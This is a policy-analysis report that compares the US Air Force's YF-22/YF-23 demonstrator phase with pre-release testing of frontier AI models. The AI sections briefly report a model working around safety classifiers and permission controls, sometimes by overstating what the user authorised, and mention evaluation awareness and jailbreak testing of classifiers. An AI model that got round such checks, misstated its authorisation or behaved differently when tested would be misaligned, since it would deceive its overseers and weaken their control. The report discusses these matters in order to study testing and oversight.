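# The Advanced Tactical Fighter demonstrators as a model for testing frontier AI before release

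## The two processes being compared

The Advanced Tactical Fighter (ATF) was the US Air Force programme that led to the F-22 Raptor. From 1986 to 1990, the Air Force paid two industrial teams to build and fly demonstrators, the YF-22 and the YF-23, before committing to either design. A demonstrator shows whether a concept works and reveals its risks. It need not meet every requirement of the production version, which is built in quantity and put into service. A company faces a similar decision whenever it finishes a frontier AI model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. It has a powerful new system and a set of test results, and must decide who may use the system. The comparison is meant to show whether a phase like the Air Force's would help the company, or whoever oversees it, decide well.

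### What the Air Force wanted

The ATF was to succeed the F-15 Eagle, which the Air Force relied on to win control of the air. A new generation of Soviet fighters and surface-to-air missiles prompted the search for a replacement in the late 1970s, according to *Northrop-McDonnell Douglas YF-23A Black Widow II*, the National Museum of the US Air Force's fact sheet on the losing aircraft. *Aircraft Development* (1991) lists the main elements of the design concept as stealth, advanced materials, engines that could hold supersonic speed without afterburner, and highly integrated avionics. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published that report shortly before the Air Force chose a winner.

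Stealth means designing an aircraft so that enemy sensors detect it late or not at all. Most of the effort goes into shapes and materials that send little radar energy back, but engine heat and the aircraft's own radio transmissions can also reveal it, as Landis notes in *Flashback*, a short history of the YF-23 from an Air Force history office. Supercruise means flying supersonic without an afterburner, which adds thrust by injecting extra fuel into the engine's exhaust. A fighter that needs its afterburner to go supersonic cannot stay supersonic for long, because the afterburner empties the tanks quickly. Avionics are the aircraft's electronics, and the Air Force wanted them to work as one system that could detect, identify and engage an enemy beyond the pilot's visual range.

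These aims conflicted. Mullin, who managed the winning team throughout the competition, explains how in *Winning the ATF* (2012), a first-hand but partisan account. Fighters of the day relied on external fuel tanks for range, but such tanks reflect radar strongly. A stealthy aircraft therefore has to carry its fuel and missiles inside, which makes it bigger and harder to push to supersonic speed without afterburners. The Air Force would not let designers solve this problem by giving up agility. It also limited the average production cost to $35 million and take-off weight to 50,000 pounds. No air superiority fighter had combined these technologies before, so GAO considered cost estimates drawn from earlier aircraft imprecise.

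### Two teams, 1985 to 1991

In September 1983 the Air Force gave seven companies $1 million each to define a concept: Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop and Rockwell. In the next phase, Demonstration and Validation (Dem/Val), the contractors would mature the technology. The early plan for this phase was quite unlike what eventually happened. GAO's *DOD Acquisition* (1986), a case study from the months before the Air Force picked its contractors, describes up to four fixed-price contracts and 33 months of work. The final request for proposals, which set out what bidders should offer, was issued on 8 October 1985 and did not call for a flying aircraft. Mullin recalls that bidders were competing to do laboratory demonstrations, simulation and more detailed design on paper.

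The Air Force then changed the plan twice. Late in 1985 it made the stealth requirement far stricter, which pushed the deadline for proposals to 18 February 1986. On 28 May 1986, in response to the Packard Commission, a presidential panel on defence procurement, it restructured the programme so that each winner would build and fly two aircraft and demonstrate a prototype avionics system. GAO reported that the number of contractors would fall from three or four to two, and that the phase would run to 1991 instead of 1989. GAO called the new scheme a "modified flyoff". In a flyoff, rival aircraft fly the same tests and the customer compares them directly, but each team later flew its own test programme.

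Lockheed concluded in 1985 that it could not win the final round alone. In June 1986 it agreed with Boeing and General Dynamics that all three would keep competing, and that if one of them won, it would lead and the three would split the work equally. Northrop and McDonnell Douglas made a similar agreement. On 31 October 1986 the Air Force chose Lockheed and Northrop and gave each a fixed-price contract for $691 million, so five of the seven companies stayed in the programme as two teams. The government's money did not cover the full cost, and by the end of 1990, according to Mullin, the three partners on the Lockheed side had put in $675 million of their own.

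Dem/Val lasted 50 months, from 3 November 1986 to 31 December 1990, and flying took up about the last four. On the ground, the teams refined the requirements through studies and built and demonstrated critical subsystems, while General Electric and Pratt & Whitney developed competing engines. The YF-23 first flew on 27 August 1990, by Landis's account, and the YF-22 followed on 29 September. The Lockheed team finished its flight tests on 28 December.

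The Lockheed team delivered its proposal for the next phase, about 30,000 pages long, on 31 December 1990, and the Air Force spent the first months of 1991 evaluating the two bids. Air Force Secretary Donald Rice named the winners on 23 April 1991: the Lockheed team for the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney for the engine. Rice said that both aircraft had met the requirements, but that the Air Force had more confidence in the winners to manage the programme and deliver on time and at cost.

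Full-scale development, also called Engineering and Manufacturing Development, came next. In this phase, one team designs and tests the aircraft that will go into production. In January 1991 the programme office put the total cost of 750 aircraft at about $54.9 billion in 1985 dollars, a figure that GAO reported without verifying. That is roughly forty times the combined value of the two Dem/Val airframe contracts, so the demonstrators were cheap compared with the cost of choosing the wrong design.

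### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each calculation feeds into the next. In pre-training, the developer runs vast quantities of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the raw network into a usable product, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, including many copies at once.

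The next steps vary by developer, but one case illustrates the general process. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting how it tested the model. During training, the company took snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive points. It also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which let testers see what the model could do when it did not refuse. Because early signs pointed to very strong general capabilities, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review looked for signs that the model might act against Anthropic's intentions and damage the company's infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

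Testing then showed a large increase in hacking ability. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for several kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because of the cyber results, Anthropic did not release the model generally and gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. This limited release came at most about two months after the model was first used internally.

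The middle step, internal use, had no equivalent in Dem/Val. Staff at an AI company use a new model for real work on real systems before its evaluation is over, whereas no squadron flew the YF-22 on patrol while test pilots were still learning how it handled. Internal use both yields evidence and carries risk. When Anthropic monitored internal use of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

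Release can also be partial. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had additional safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 but gave access only to a small number of trusted partners. This resembles a staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups of users and makes a new decision between steps.

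Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Its results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and further training to get the most out of a model. If they put in too little effort, a strong model looks weak. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos Preview card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation that put it at risk of underestimating the model. The model had also reached the ceiling of many of the most objective tests, so the company relied on trend lines and its own staff's impressions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently during the test, a problem called evaluation awareness that no aircraft designer has had to face.

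### The argument from analogy

No one appears to have proposed the ATF itself as a model for testing AI. The closest existing work is a 2023 National Academies study of how the Air Force tests AI-enabled systems. One chapter starts from the service's history of flight testing, but the study is about testing for the Air Force's own purposes.

The argument from analogy is that Dem/Val helped the Air Force make a large commitment on better evidence because of certain features of the phase and of what it tested. Since frontier AI has those features or could acquire them, the argument goes, a similar phase before release would help there too. Each of the six premises below makes one claim about the fighter and one about AI, and either may be false.

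1. Building and testing a demonstrator reveals risks that analysis misses. If calculation and simulation had already told the Air Force all it needed to know, the four aircraft were an expensive ceremony. The record is less tidy than the premise suggests. Mullin relates that wind tunnel tests in April 1988 showed that his team's design would not supercruise, and the team reshaped the fuselage more than two years before anything flew. Cheaper tests, in other words, caught a fatal flaw first. AI developers have less to fall back on, since no one can yet read off from a training plan, or from the weights, everything a model will be able to do. Anthropic learned how well Mythos Preview could attack software by trying it.

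2. Testers can judge the results against the developer's own prior prediction. Each ATF team was to lodge a sealed prediction, a forecast of its aircraft's performance, before the Air Force measured the aircraft against it. The idea suits an unfinished product: an accurate forecast is evidence that the developer understands its design, and that understanding carries over to the production version even where the demonstrator's exact speed does not. To copy the method, an AI developer would have to forecast something that testers can measure. Extrapolating from earlier models is a start, but the gains that Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview were above its previous trend.

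3. Two teams under limited competition serve better than one team or an open race. Competition is limited when someone restricts, by design, the number of entrants, what the customer compares and what rivals learn about each other. With a single team, the Air Force would have had no alternative if the design failed. In an open race, everyone has reason to cut testing short. The Air Force could choose a point in between because it was the only customer and paid a large part of the bill. AI companies sell to the public, raise their own capital and set their own release dates, so it is not obvious who would do the limiting.

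4. The article under test resembles the article in service. This was only partly true of the fighter, and deliberately so. While one group of engineers built the YF-22, Mullin's team had others at work on a separate design for the production F-22. AI looks better placed at first sight, because a developer can release the very file that it tested. The file is not the whole product, however. Safeguards, tools and users all change between the test and the market, and a model with evaluation awareness may change its conduct as well.

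5. The capability stays contained until the decision to commit. At the end of 1990 the Air Force had four demonstrators, and no one could have turned them into a fleet without factories, trained crews and many years of funding. The plan at that point had production running until 2014. A finished model needs no factory. The weights that go through the tests are already the product, staff are already using them, and a thief who copied the file would have the capability without any further decision by the developer. Anthropic counts security against theft of the weights among the measures on which its judgement of the risk depends.

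6. Someone can act on the result. A test matters only if it leads to a gate, a decision point at which someone can stop, delay or alter the next step. The ATF had several, and not all of them were in the Air Force's hands. In April 1990 the Secretary of Defense put back the start of production by two years. Congress then barred the Air Force from spending its 1991 appropriation on full-scale development, partly because, as GAO reported, it doubted that the aircraft was ready for it. With Mythos Preview the gate was the developer's own. Anthropic restricted the release, and stated that its safety policy had not required it to.

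Some of the premises matter more than others. A testing phase for AI could still be worth having without a second team, or with rough forecasts instead of sealed ones. But it needs containment and the power to act on the results. If a model can leak or do damage during the test, the test itself exposes the world to the danger it is meant to find. If nobody can hold back a release, even good results come too late to be useful.

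## What the demonstrators were built to show

A test is easier to contain, and its results are easier to act on, when the thing being tested is still far from the product people will use. The ATF demonstrators were far from finished fighters. The YF-22 carried none of the electronics it would have needed to fight, and the design Lockheed offered for production was not the one that flew. Some of these differences were deliberate, and others were an accident of how flying was added to the programme. A finished AI model may already be the product people will use.

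### Prototypes and demonstrators

People in the defence business use the word "prototype" loosely. Drezner (1992), in *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, tried to define it for the Pentagon. The study, by the research institute RAND, drew on published material about 287 weapon systems and a survey of 41 American programmes. Drezner rejected the widest definition, any hardware used for testing, because it includes the test aircraft that a manufacturer builds to show that a design meets the contract, once everyone expects production to follow. A prototype is defined by its intended use, however finished it looks. It is meant to generate information about risk while there is still time to use it. Its builders expect to change the design, and cancelling the programme is one possible result.

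A prototype can leave a lot out. In Drezner's account, its builders concentrate on the few high-risk areas on which success depends and save time and money on the rest. The result is not a system that forces could deploy. The airframe of a prototype fighter, for instance, may not be strong enough for a full service life.

Drezner also sorts prototypes by purpose. Some only establish that a technology works. Some explore what a new design could do for a particular mission while the design can still change, and these are closest to what this report calls demonstrators. Others test whether a nearly settled design meets detailed requirements, including that a factory can build it and mechanics can maintain it. One prototype seldom serves all three purposes, because an aircraft cheap and flexible enough for exploring an idea will lack the features needed to test a production design.

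Lockheed's Have Blue, which never went into service, is a clear example of a demonstrator. According to Mullin, a small team built two of the faceted aircraft for about $30 million and first flew one in December 1977. Measurements showed that a very low radar signature was achievable, and on that basis the Air Force ordered a stealth aircraft, the F-117, in November 1978.

### How flying aircraft came into the plan

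Without the Packard Commission, the ATF might have had no flying demonstrators. Its chairman was David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard. As Deputy Secretary of Defense from 1969 to 1971, he had tried to make the services fly before they bought, but they resisted, and Drezner notes that they never fully applied the policy. In February 1986 his commission returned to the idea and urged the Pentagon to give high priority to building and testing prototypes of whole systems and subsystems before full-scale development. It said the tests should show that the new technology could substantially improve military capability and should provide a realistic basis for estimating costs.

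The Air Force followed this advice in May, when it added the aircraft and the avionics prototype to its request. At the same time, it cut the number of winners from as many as four to two, partly because aircraft are expensive. Lockheed submitted a rewritten bid at the end of July. According to Mullin, the company estimated that the work would cost $1.1 billion, while the government was offering $691 million.

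The work on the ground stayed in the plan, and the aircraft joined it on rather loose terms.

Those terms were "best effort", meaning that a contractor undertook to work towards a goal but did not guarantee a particular result. Mullin recalls that the prototypes had no detailed specifications, only a general statement of requirements. Manoeuvrability was an exception, which the Air Force spelled out more fully than any other kind of performance so that nobody would trade it away for stealth. Otherwise, if a demonstrator fell short of a target, the shortfall would have been treated as a finding and not as a breach of contract.

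Under best effort, each team could also choose what to demonstrate. Mullin's team decided one YF-22 should be able to launch missiles, which the Air Force had not asked for. The team had less freedom in how it divided the money. The contract reserved $293.5 million for avionics so that the team could not spend everything on the aircraft.

These terms suit exploration, but a team that picks its own demonstrations will tend to pick ones it expects to go well. Lockheed's missile launches and its manoeuvres with the nose pointed far above the direction of flight yielded data, but they also impressed the Air Force. AI developers largely choose their own evaluations, so they are working on something close to best-effort terms, though no customer has set those terms.

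### Three strands of work

Dem/Val had three strands, one of which was building and flying aircraft. Another was the system specification, the document that fixes what the production aircraft must do. The programme office stated what it wanted and let the teams decide how to achieve it. It also treated its requirements as provisional. If a requirement pushed the aircraft over the cost or weight limits, the teams were to propose a change.

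They worked this out through trade studies, which compare design options by their effects on cost, weight and performance. Mullin's team did more than 200 in 1987 and 1988, on matters ranging from the number of missiles to hydraulic pressure. But many of his engineers wanted to treat the requirements as fixed and get on with designing a fast aeroplane, and many people in the Air Force were reluctant to give anything up.

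Some expensive goals were still cut back. The internal load fell from eight missiles to six. Thrust reversers, which turn an engine's exhaust forwards to stop an aircraft on a short runway, had proved heavy on a research version of the F-15. In late 1987 the programme office dropped them and accepted a runway of 3,000 feet instead of 2,000.

The Air Force also relaxed the weight limit. In December 1988 Mullin told General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, that a 50,000-pound aircraft could not meet the full set of requirements. Welch changed some of them during the meeting, and the two agreed that 55,000 pounds was more realistic. The figure eventually reached 60,000 pounds, which required more powerful engines. Early in 1989 the Air Force also capped the avionics at $9 million per aircraft, because engineers had been proposing systems that would cost $15 million to $20 million.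 These trade-offs were among the most useful results of the phase, and the teams made them before any demonstrator had flown.

Each team also had to build a separate ground prototype of its avionics, with working hardware and software in a laboratory. Lockheed's team first demonstrated four subsystems separately, including the radar and the central processor. It then joined them at a Boeing centre in Seattle and showed the result to the Air Force for a week. Finally, it installed the whole system in a Boeing 757 airliner, which had room for up to 20 engineers to work on it in flight. Northrop's team used a smaller airliner, a BAC One-Eleven. The Air Force did not require either flying laboratory.

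At the peak in late 1988, 1,600 engineers were working on avionics on the Lockheed side. That summer, the Air Force's scientific advisers had objected that the team had not connected its design to the combat missions it was for. Mullin maintains that the engineers had done this work but explained it badly. A small task force reviewed the design, recommended a few changes and satisfied the advisers.

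Each team also built two aircraft, one with General Electric's engines and one with Pratt & Whitney's, to show that the concept was viable in flight and that the engineers' predictions were sound. For stealth, the Air Force required a separate full-scale model, mounted on a tall pole at a radar range. Its outer shape had to match the planned production aircraft exactly. Lockheed's team finished testing its model in March 1990, half a year before the YF-22 first flew.

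No single object, then, represented the whole fighter. An early version of its shape flew over the Mojave Desert, its electronics flew in an airliner, its radar signature was measured using a model on a pole, and the production design was still on paper. Stealing a YF-22 would therefore have taught a spy a great deal without giving them an F-22.

### From the YF-22 to the F-22

Lockheed's team threw out its first design in July 1987 because it was far too heavy and would have met few of the main requirements, then took three months to produce a replacement. By May 1988 the team had to freeze the YF-22's shape to build it, so the demonstrator reflected an early version of a design that kept changing. Its rear fuselage was bulkier than necessary because the nozzles still had provisions for thrust reversers, which the Air Force had dropped.

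Meanwhile, a group under its own chief engineer continued with the production design, known as the Preferred System Concept. Mullin lists the main changes: the aircraft became two feet shorter, at 62 feet, the sweep of the wing's leading edge fell from 48 degrees to 42, and the span grew from 43 feet to 44.5. Each new version required new analysis of speed, weight, range and radar signature. In January 1990 the managers asked the chief executives of the three companies for another $30 million for one last round of design, which ended in August, about a month before the YF-22 first flew.

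The flights therefore came too late to contribute much to the design that Lockheed proposed at the end of the year, but they could test how accurate the engineers' forecasts were.

Dick Hardy, who ran Boeing's part of the work, claimed a closer match between the two aircraft. In remarks that Mullin appends to his history, Hardy says his team won partly because it had built a prototype "of the production configuration" and so had demonstrated risky features such as the missile bays. He says Northrop's aircraft had its bays in the wrong place. Hardy was on the winning side, and his claim holds for the general layout but not for the details. The wing, the cockpit position, the shape of the tail fins and the internal structure all changed before the F-22 flew in September 1997.

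The Air Force could accept demonstrators that only loosely resembled the production fighter because it was buying evidence about a concept and about the people who would develop it.

### What could serve as a demonstrator in AI

An AI developer might use several things as a demonstrator. The cheapest is a small trial run. Before committing tens of thousands of chips to full-scale training, a developer can train much smaller models with the same methods on the same kind of data to see whether the approach works, much as aircraft designers test a model in a wind tunnel. A small model is fairly safe to build because it lacks the abilities that make a frontier model worrying, but this also means that tests on it cannot establish whether the large model will have those abilities.

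An intermediate checkpoint, or snapshot, comes closer because it is full-sized and the developer can still change what follows. In that respect it is the nearest thing in AI to the YF-22. But unlike an aircraft frozen early, which has parts missing, a late checkpoint may already be able to do nearly everything the finished model will do. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview weeks before the company announced it. Checkpoints are also not what a developer most wants to report on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives results for the final snapshots unless otherwise specified.

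Some models never leave the company, such as the "helpful only" versions that developers keep for testing. These lack the safeguards that make the released model safer, so losing one to theft or a leak would be worse than losing the released model. The opposite was true of the YF-22, which lacked much of what would make the F-22 dangerous to an enemy.

Developers can also vary the test article to suit the question, as the Air Force did when it measured radar signature with a model on a pole and tested electronics in an airliner. Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5, without the additional safeguards, to assess the model's underlying capabilities, and Fable 5, with them, to learn what an ordinary user would experience. Unlike the pole model and the airliner, neither of which was a fighter, both of Anthropic's configurations contain the complete model.

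A limited preview puts a model to work for a few outside users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and released a later model, Mythos 5, in June, much as the F-22 followed the YF-22. The company describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases, or somewhat stronger. But the preview was already a product, with few customers and a price more than double that of its successors. The partners used it to secure real software, which is like an air force sending its demonstrators to a front-line base.

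Hardware engineers often track this kind of progress with technology readiness levels. The scale runs from 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, where the actual system has proved itself in operation. A prototype that works in an operational environment is at level 7. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that the scale suits AI badly because a system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They discuss narrow military systems, such as target-recognition software. Frontier models pose a further problem because the scale relies on the prototype and the actual system being different, with work to be done in between. A developer could move a frontier model from level 7 to level 9 without changing it, just by letting people use it.

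### When the demonstrator is the product

The model Anthropic released to the public in June 2026 was the same one that testers had probed for its usefulness to hackers and makers of biological weapons. Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5, the restricted version, according to Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

One of the two YF-22s became a museum exhibit. The other kept flying tests until an accident, then served as an antenna test rig before going into storage. The F-22 entered service in December 2005, fifteen years after the demonstrators' 1990 flights.

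Much of that delay came from shrinking budgets after the Cold War, so the F-117 gives a fairer idea of the minimum time needed. Lockheed began producing it long before flight testing was complete, but by Mullin's dates, almost six years still passed between Have Blue's first flight and the first operational F-117s in October 1983.

It took those years to make what a demonstrator lacks: an airframe built to last, combat electronics that fit inside it, and the tools and factories to produce it in quantity. The tools for the YF-22 had gone well over budget and could be used only for the two demonstrators. The delay came from the work of building hardware and was not imposed as a safety measure. A finished AI model needs no comparable work before release, and the computers it needs are already running.

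A serious reply to this is that the weights are not the product, because the developer adds safeguards, system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of a user's conversation) and sometimes further training before the trained model reaches the public. On this view, these additions are a production step of their own.

The June release partly supports the reply. In April Anthropic said it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and it then spent months improving them. The resulting classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Outsiders attacked the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past them. But the UK's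 AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt on its website, leaving the fix in training for future models. It revised one of the safeguards within two days of the launch. These changes were real engineering, and someone who tested only the bare weights would have missed them.

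It is quite different from full-scale development. Lockheed spent the 1990s adding abilities that the YF-22 lacked, whereas Anthropic's classifiers restrict access to abilities its model already has. When a classifier catches a risky request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. More than 95 per cent of sessions involve no such substitution, and in those Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and partners could use it from the same day.

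A developer could also skip this production step. The F-22 needed its electronics to work as a fighter, but a model works without classifiers, and for many customers it works better. Every false alarm is a reason to loosen them. Anthropic concedes that it set its classifiers broadly enough to catch some harmless requests, and it intends to narrow them as soon as it can. That may be reasonable, but it means that commercial pressure pushes developers to do less of this step.

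Further training is the best part of the reply because it changes the weights themselves. If a developer tests a checkpoint and then trains the model for another month, the tested and released models are different, and the test is a demonstration in something like the ATF sense. But the test is then weaker evidence about the released model, because the extra month may add abilities or change the model's conduct. Testers will want to examine the final version too, and at that point they are testing the product. The Air Force's remaining development work guaranteed a gap between its last test and its first squadron, but with a model, someone has to decide how long the gap will be.

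## Whether building demonstrators reduces risk

A delay between the last test and the first use is useful only if the test reveals something to act on. According to premise 1 it will, because building and trying a demonstrator reveals risks that analysis misses. Weapons programmes offer a way to check this, because for decades the Pentagon has prototyped some systems and not others, and has kept records of both. If prototypes reveal problems early, the programmes that built them should stay closer to their budgets and schedules, but researchers have generally been unable to show that they do.

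### Programmes with and without prototypes

Drezner's data on past programmes mainly show how varied prototyping has been. To find out whether it was worthwhile, Drezner used another source, the Selected Acquisition Reports that the Pentagon sends to Congress on its largest programmes, as of December 1988. These give each programme's planned cost and schedule, called its baseline, and later figures for both. Drezner could compare durations for 61 aerospace programmes, 33 of which had prototyped, and costs for about eighty programmes of all kinds.

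| Average | Prototyped | Not prototyped |
|---|---|---|
| Planned time to first delivery (months) | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| Actual time to first delivery (months) | 102.4 | 91.0 |
| Schedule slip (months) | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Growth in total cost | 30% | 16% |
| Growth in development cost | 43% | 18% |
| Growth in production cost | 29% | 17% |

The cost figures allow for inflation and for changes in the number bought, and bigger programmes weigh more heavily in the averages. Prototyped programmes ran later and overspent by more, but results varied so much within each group that most of the differences were not statistically significant. The difference in actual duration was significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Drezner kept only the programmes that were easy to classify, the gap in cost growth narrowed, with prototyped programmes at 26 per cent and the others at 19. For aircraft alone, prototyped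 programmes had lower cost growth, at 18 per cent against 27, but that depended on a single large and troubled programme, the F-111. Without it, the average for non-prototyped aircraft was 13 per cent.

Drezner called the effect of prototypes ambiguous and did not conclude that they do harm. Measured overruns depend heavily on when a programme sets its baseline. Suppose a flight test shows that a wing needs an expensive redesign. Officials who set the baseline after the test can include the redesign, and the programme may finish on budget, but with an earlier baseline the redesign counts as an overrun. A late delivery can also mean that engineers found a fault and took the time to fix it. Cost and schedule do not measure how well the finished weapon works for the money, which is what the Pentagon most wants to know. Nor do the averages show that prototyping raises spending in development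 and saves it in production, as one might expect.

RAND had examined the question more closely a decade earlier in *The Use of Prototypes in Weapon System Development* (Smith, Barbour and colleagues, 1981), which studied four programmes of the 1970s: the competitions that led to the A-10 attack aircraft and the F-16 fighter, and two for Army helicopters. In the two Air Force programmes, prototypes let engineers find and correct many design flaws faster and more cheaply than in full-scale development. The Army asked for prototypes so close to complete that engineering them was almost full-scale development, which left little to save. A sparse prototype phase could cost as little as 1 per cent of a programme's total, even with two competitors, while a thorough one could approach 10 per cent for each competitor.

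Smith and colleagues found some evidence that prototyped programmes have less cost growth, the opposite of Drezner's later result. The average difference was much larger than the cost of the prototypes. But they warned that this may not be a saving, because a team that has already built something may ask for more money at the start, and then overrun less while spending just as much. They also found little sign that the test data improved forecasts or decisions about whether to go ahead. Their four cases were too few to settle the matter, and none involved exceptional technical risk, so they are a poor guide to an aircraft as ambitious as the ATF.

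The most recent and most favourable of the three studies, Fast (2016), *An Assessment of Early Competitive Prototyping for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, concludes that early competitive prototyping lowers unit cost. In 2009 Congress required major programmes to build competing prototypes before full-scale development, unless the responsible official granted a waiver. Fast identified about 28 programmes covered by the law. Thirteen had built prototypes of some kind, eight had received waivers and seven had done no early prototyping. Fast then compared each programme's latest unit cost estimate with its baseline. Unit cost had fallen in eight of the eleven prototyped programmes that had a baseline and risen in three, by 3 per cent at most. Among the seven programmes without prototypes or waivers, it had fallen in four and risen in three, including a 21 per cent rise for a new ground-control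 system for GPS satellites.

That is more than the numbers can support. If one more of the seven had come in below its baseline, the two groups would have had almost the same rate of success. The baselines are a problem here too. Fast counts the F-35 fighter among the prototyped programmes, none of which was more than 3 per cent over. Yet *From EMD to Milestone C and Beyond* (Shackelford, 2021), a review of eight aircraft programmes by a retired Air Force general, reports that the F-35 had twice broken the legal limits on cost growth. Fast's baseline must therefore have been set after much of that growth. The KC-46 tanker, built without a competitive prototype, looks like a success in Fast's data because its unit cost had fallen by 8 per cent. By Shackelford's account, it reached full production more than five years late, and the government avoided the extra cost only because the fixed-price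 contract made the manufacturer pay it.

### Why harder programmes are more likely to prototype

All these comparisons share a weakness, because weapons programmes don't receive prototypes at random. Managers are more likely to build one when they are worried about the design, and such programmes would probably run into more trouble even without a prototype.

In 1993 Congress wanted to know whether two planned aircraft needed prototypes. The Defense Science Board (1993), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended one for the A/F-X, a stealthy attack aircraft that needed a good deal of new design. It found no reason to build one for the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, an enlarged version of a fighter the Navy already flew. It said the existing aircraft was in many ways the prototype. If every programme followed this sensible advice, the programmes with prototypes would be harder than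 those without. The waivers that Fast examined followed much the same pattern. The Navy received one for a refuelling ship that needed no new technology, and the Army received one for a troop carrier based on an existing vehicle.

A made-up example shows how far this can distort the averages. Suppose that difficult programmes would have overrun by 45 per cent without prototypes, and that prototyping cut this to 30 per cent. Suppose also that easy programmes, which nobody prototypes, overrun by 16 per cent. The averages would then match the ones Drezner reported, and prototyping would look harmful even though it had removed a third of the difficult programmes' overrun. But the averages would be the same if the difficult programmes would have overrun by 30 per cent anyway and the prototypes had no effect.

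Telling these cases apart requires knowing how difficult each programme was before it began, and Drezner found no consistent way to measure that. The comparison may also leave out some of the most useful prototypes. If a prototype leads the Pentagon to cancel a bad idea, the programme never makes a first delivery, so it cannot appear in an average of delivery times.

### The F-22 after its demonstrators

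The F-22 programme prototyped heavily and still ran far over budget and behind schedule. *Lessons Learned from the F/A-22 and F/A-18 E/F*, a RAND study (Younossi, Stem and colleagues, 2005), examined the official reports up to the end of 2001. By then development was more than 52 months behind its original schedule, and its cost had grown by $7.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The aircraft had taken 76 per cent longer than planned to make its first flight. Of the fighters the study compared, only the F-14 had costs that grew faster.

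Service entry also slipped. Plans made in the 1980s, before anyone had built a demonstrator, aimed for 1995. Niemi, writing for the Air Force's Air University, reports that in 1991, after seeing the flight results, the service forecast that the fighter would be ready in 2001. That forecast is the fairer baseline. The Congressional Research Service (2008) dates initial operational capability to late 2005. Meanwhile, the Air Force cut its order from 750 aircraft to 648, then to 339, 277 and finally 187.

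Engineering failures explain only part of this. The Soviet fighters that the F-22 was meant to counter never arrived in the expected numbers. Congress cut the development budget, and Shackelford reports that in 1996 the Secretary of the Air Force said cuts since 1991 had added about $2 billion to the cost of development and 32 months to the schedule. The secretary had a programme to defend, and the figures do not cover what happened later. But by the time the Defense Science Board reviewed the programme in 1993, a shortage of money had already delayed the first flight by 11 months. The board warned that the extra time would not reduce the programme's risk, because engineers had to wait to work on problems they already knew about.

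Comparing the F-22 with the Super Hornet partly separates these causes. The Super Hornet had no demonstrator, but it entered full-scale development within a year of the F-22 and faced the same shrinking defence budget after the Cold War. It took only 2 per cent longer than planned to reach its first flight, and Younossi and colleagues found that it was the only fighter in their comparison to complete development below its estimated cost. The end of the Cold War therefore did not by itself cause delays and cost overruns in every fighter programme.

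But the Navy's programme had steadier funding, with only two small cuts by Congress in twelve years. It was also much less ambitious, since it reused most of the electronics from the earlier F/A-18 and relied on companies that had already built that aircraft together. The F-22 needed a new airframe, new engines and new electronics all at once, and its three main contractors had split the work equally. Younossi and colleagues think this artificial division may have added to the delays and the cost. A comparison of two aircraft cannot show how much funding, ambition and organisation each mattered, but it does show that having a demonstrator did not make up for the F-22's disadvantages in all three.

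### What the YF-22 could not reveal

The F-22's worst technical trouble was in its avionics. In 1993, four years before the first F-22 flew, the Defense Science Board had named them the greatest technical risk. In 1997 an official review allowed 12 more months to finish the avionics and raised the estimate for full-scale development to $18.7 billion, according to GAO's *F-22 Aircraft* (1999). The test aircraft with the complete avionics arrived a year late. Shackelford writes that the software locked up when crews used the radar, communications, navigation and electronic warfare systems together.

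Flying the YF-22 could not have revealed this. The Defense Science Board described the YF-22, like the prototypes of the 1970s, as a "bare air vehicle". Such aircraft can show how a new shape flies, whether the controls work and how the engines and airframe affect each other, but they cannot test electronics they do not carry. They are also poor evidence of how much the production aircraft will weigh or how long its structure will last.

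The Lockheed team had built a separate avionics prototype during Dem/Val and flown it in an airliner, which reduced some of the risk. But in 1993 engineers were still designing a new central processor and had a lot of software left to write. The prototype had shown that the idea could work, but not that this processor and this software would work together. Defense Industry Daily's *RAND PAF* lists, among the lessons RAND drew from the F-22, that developers should demonstrate new avionics along with new airframes.

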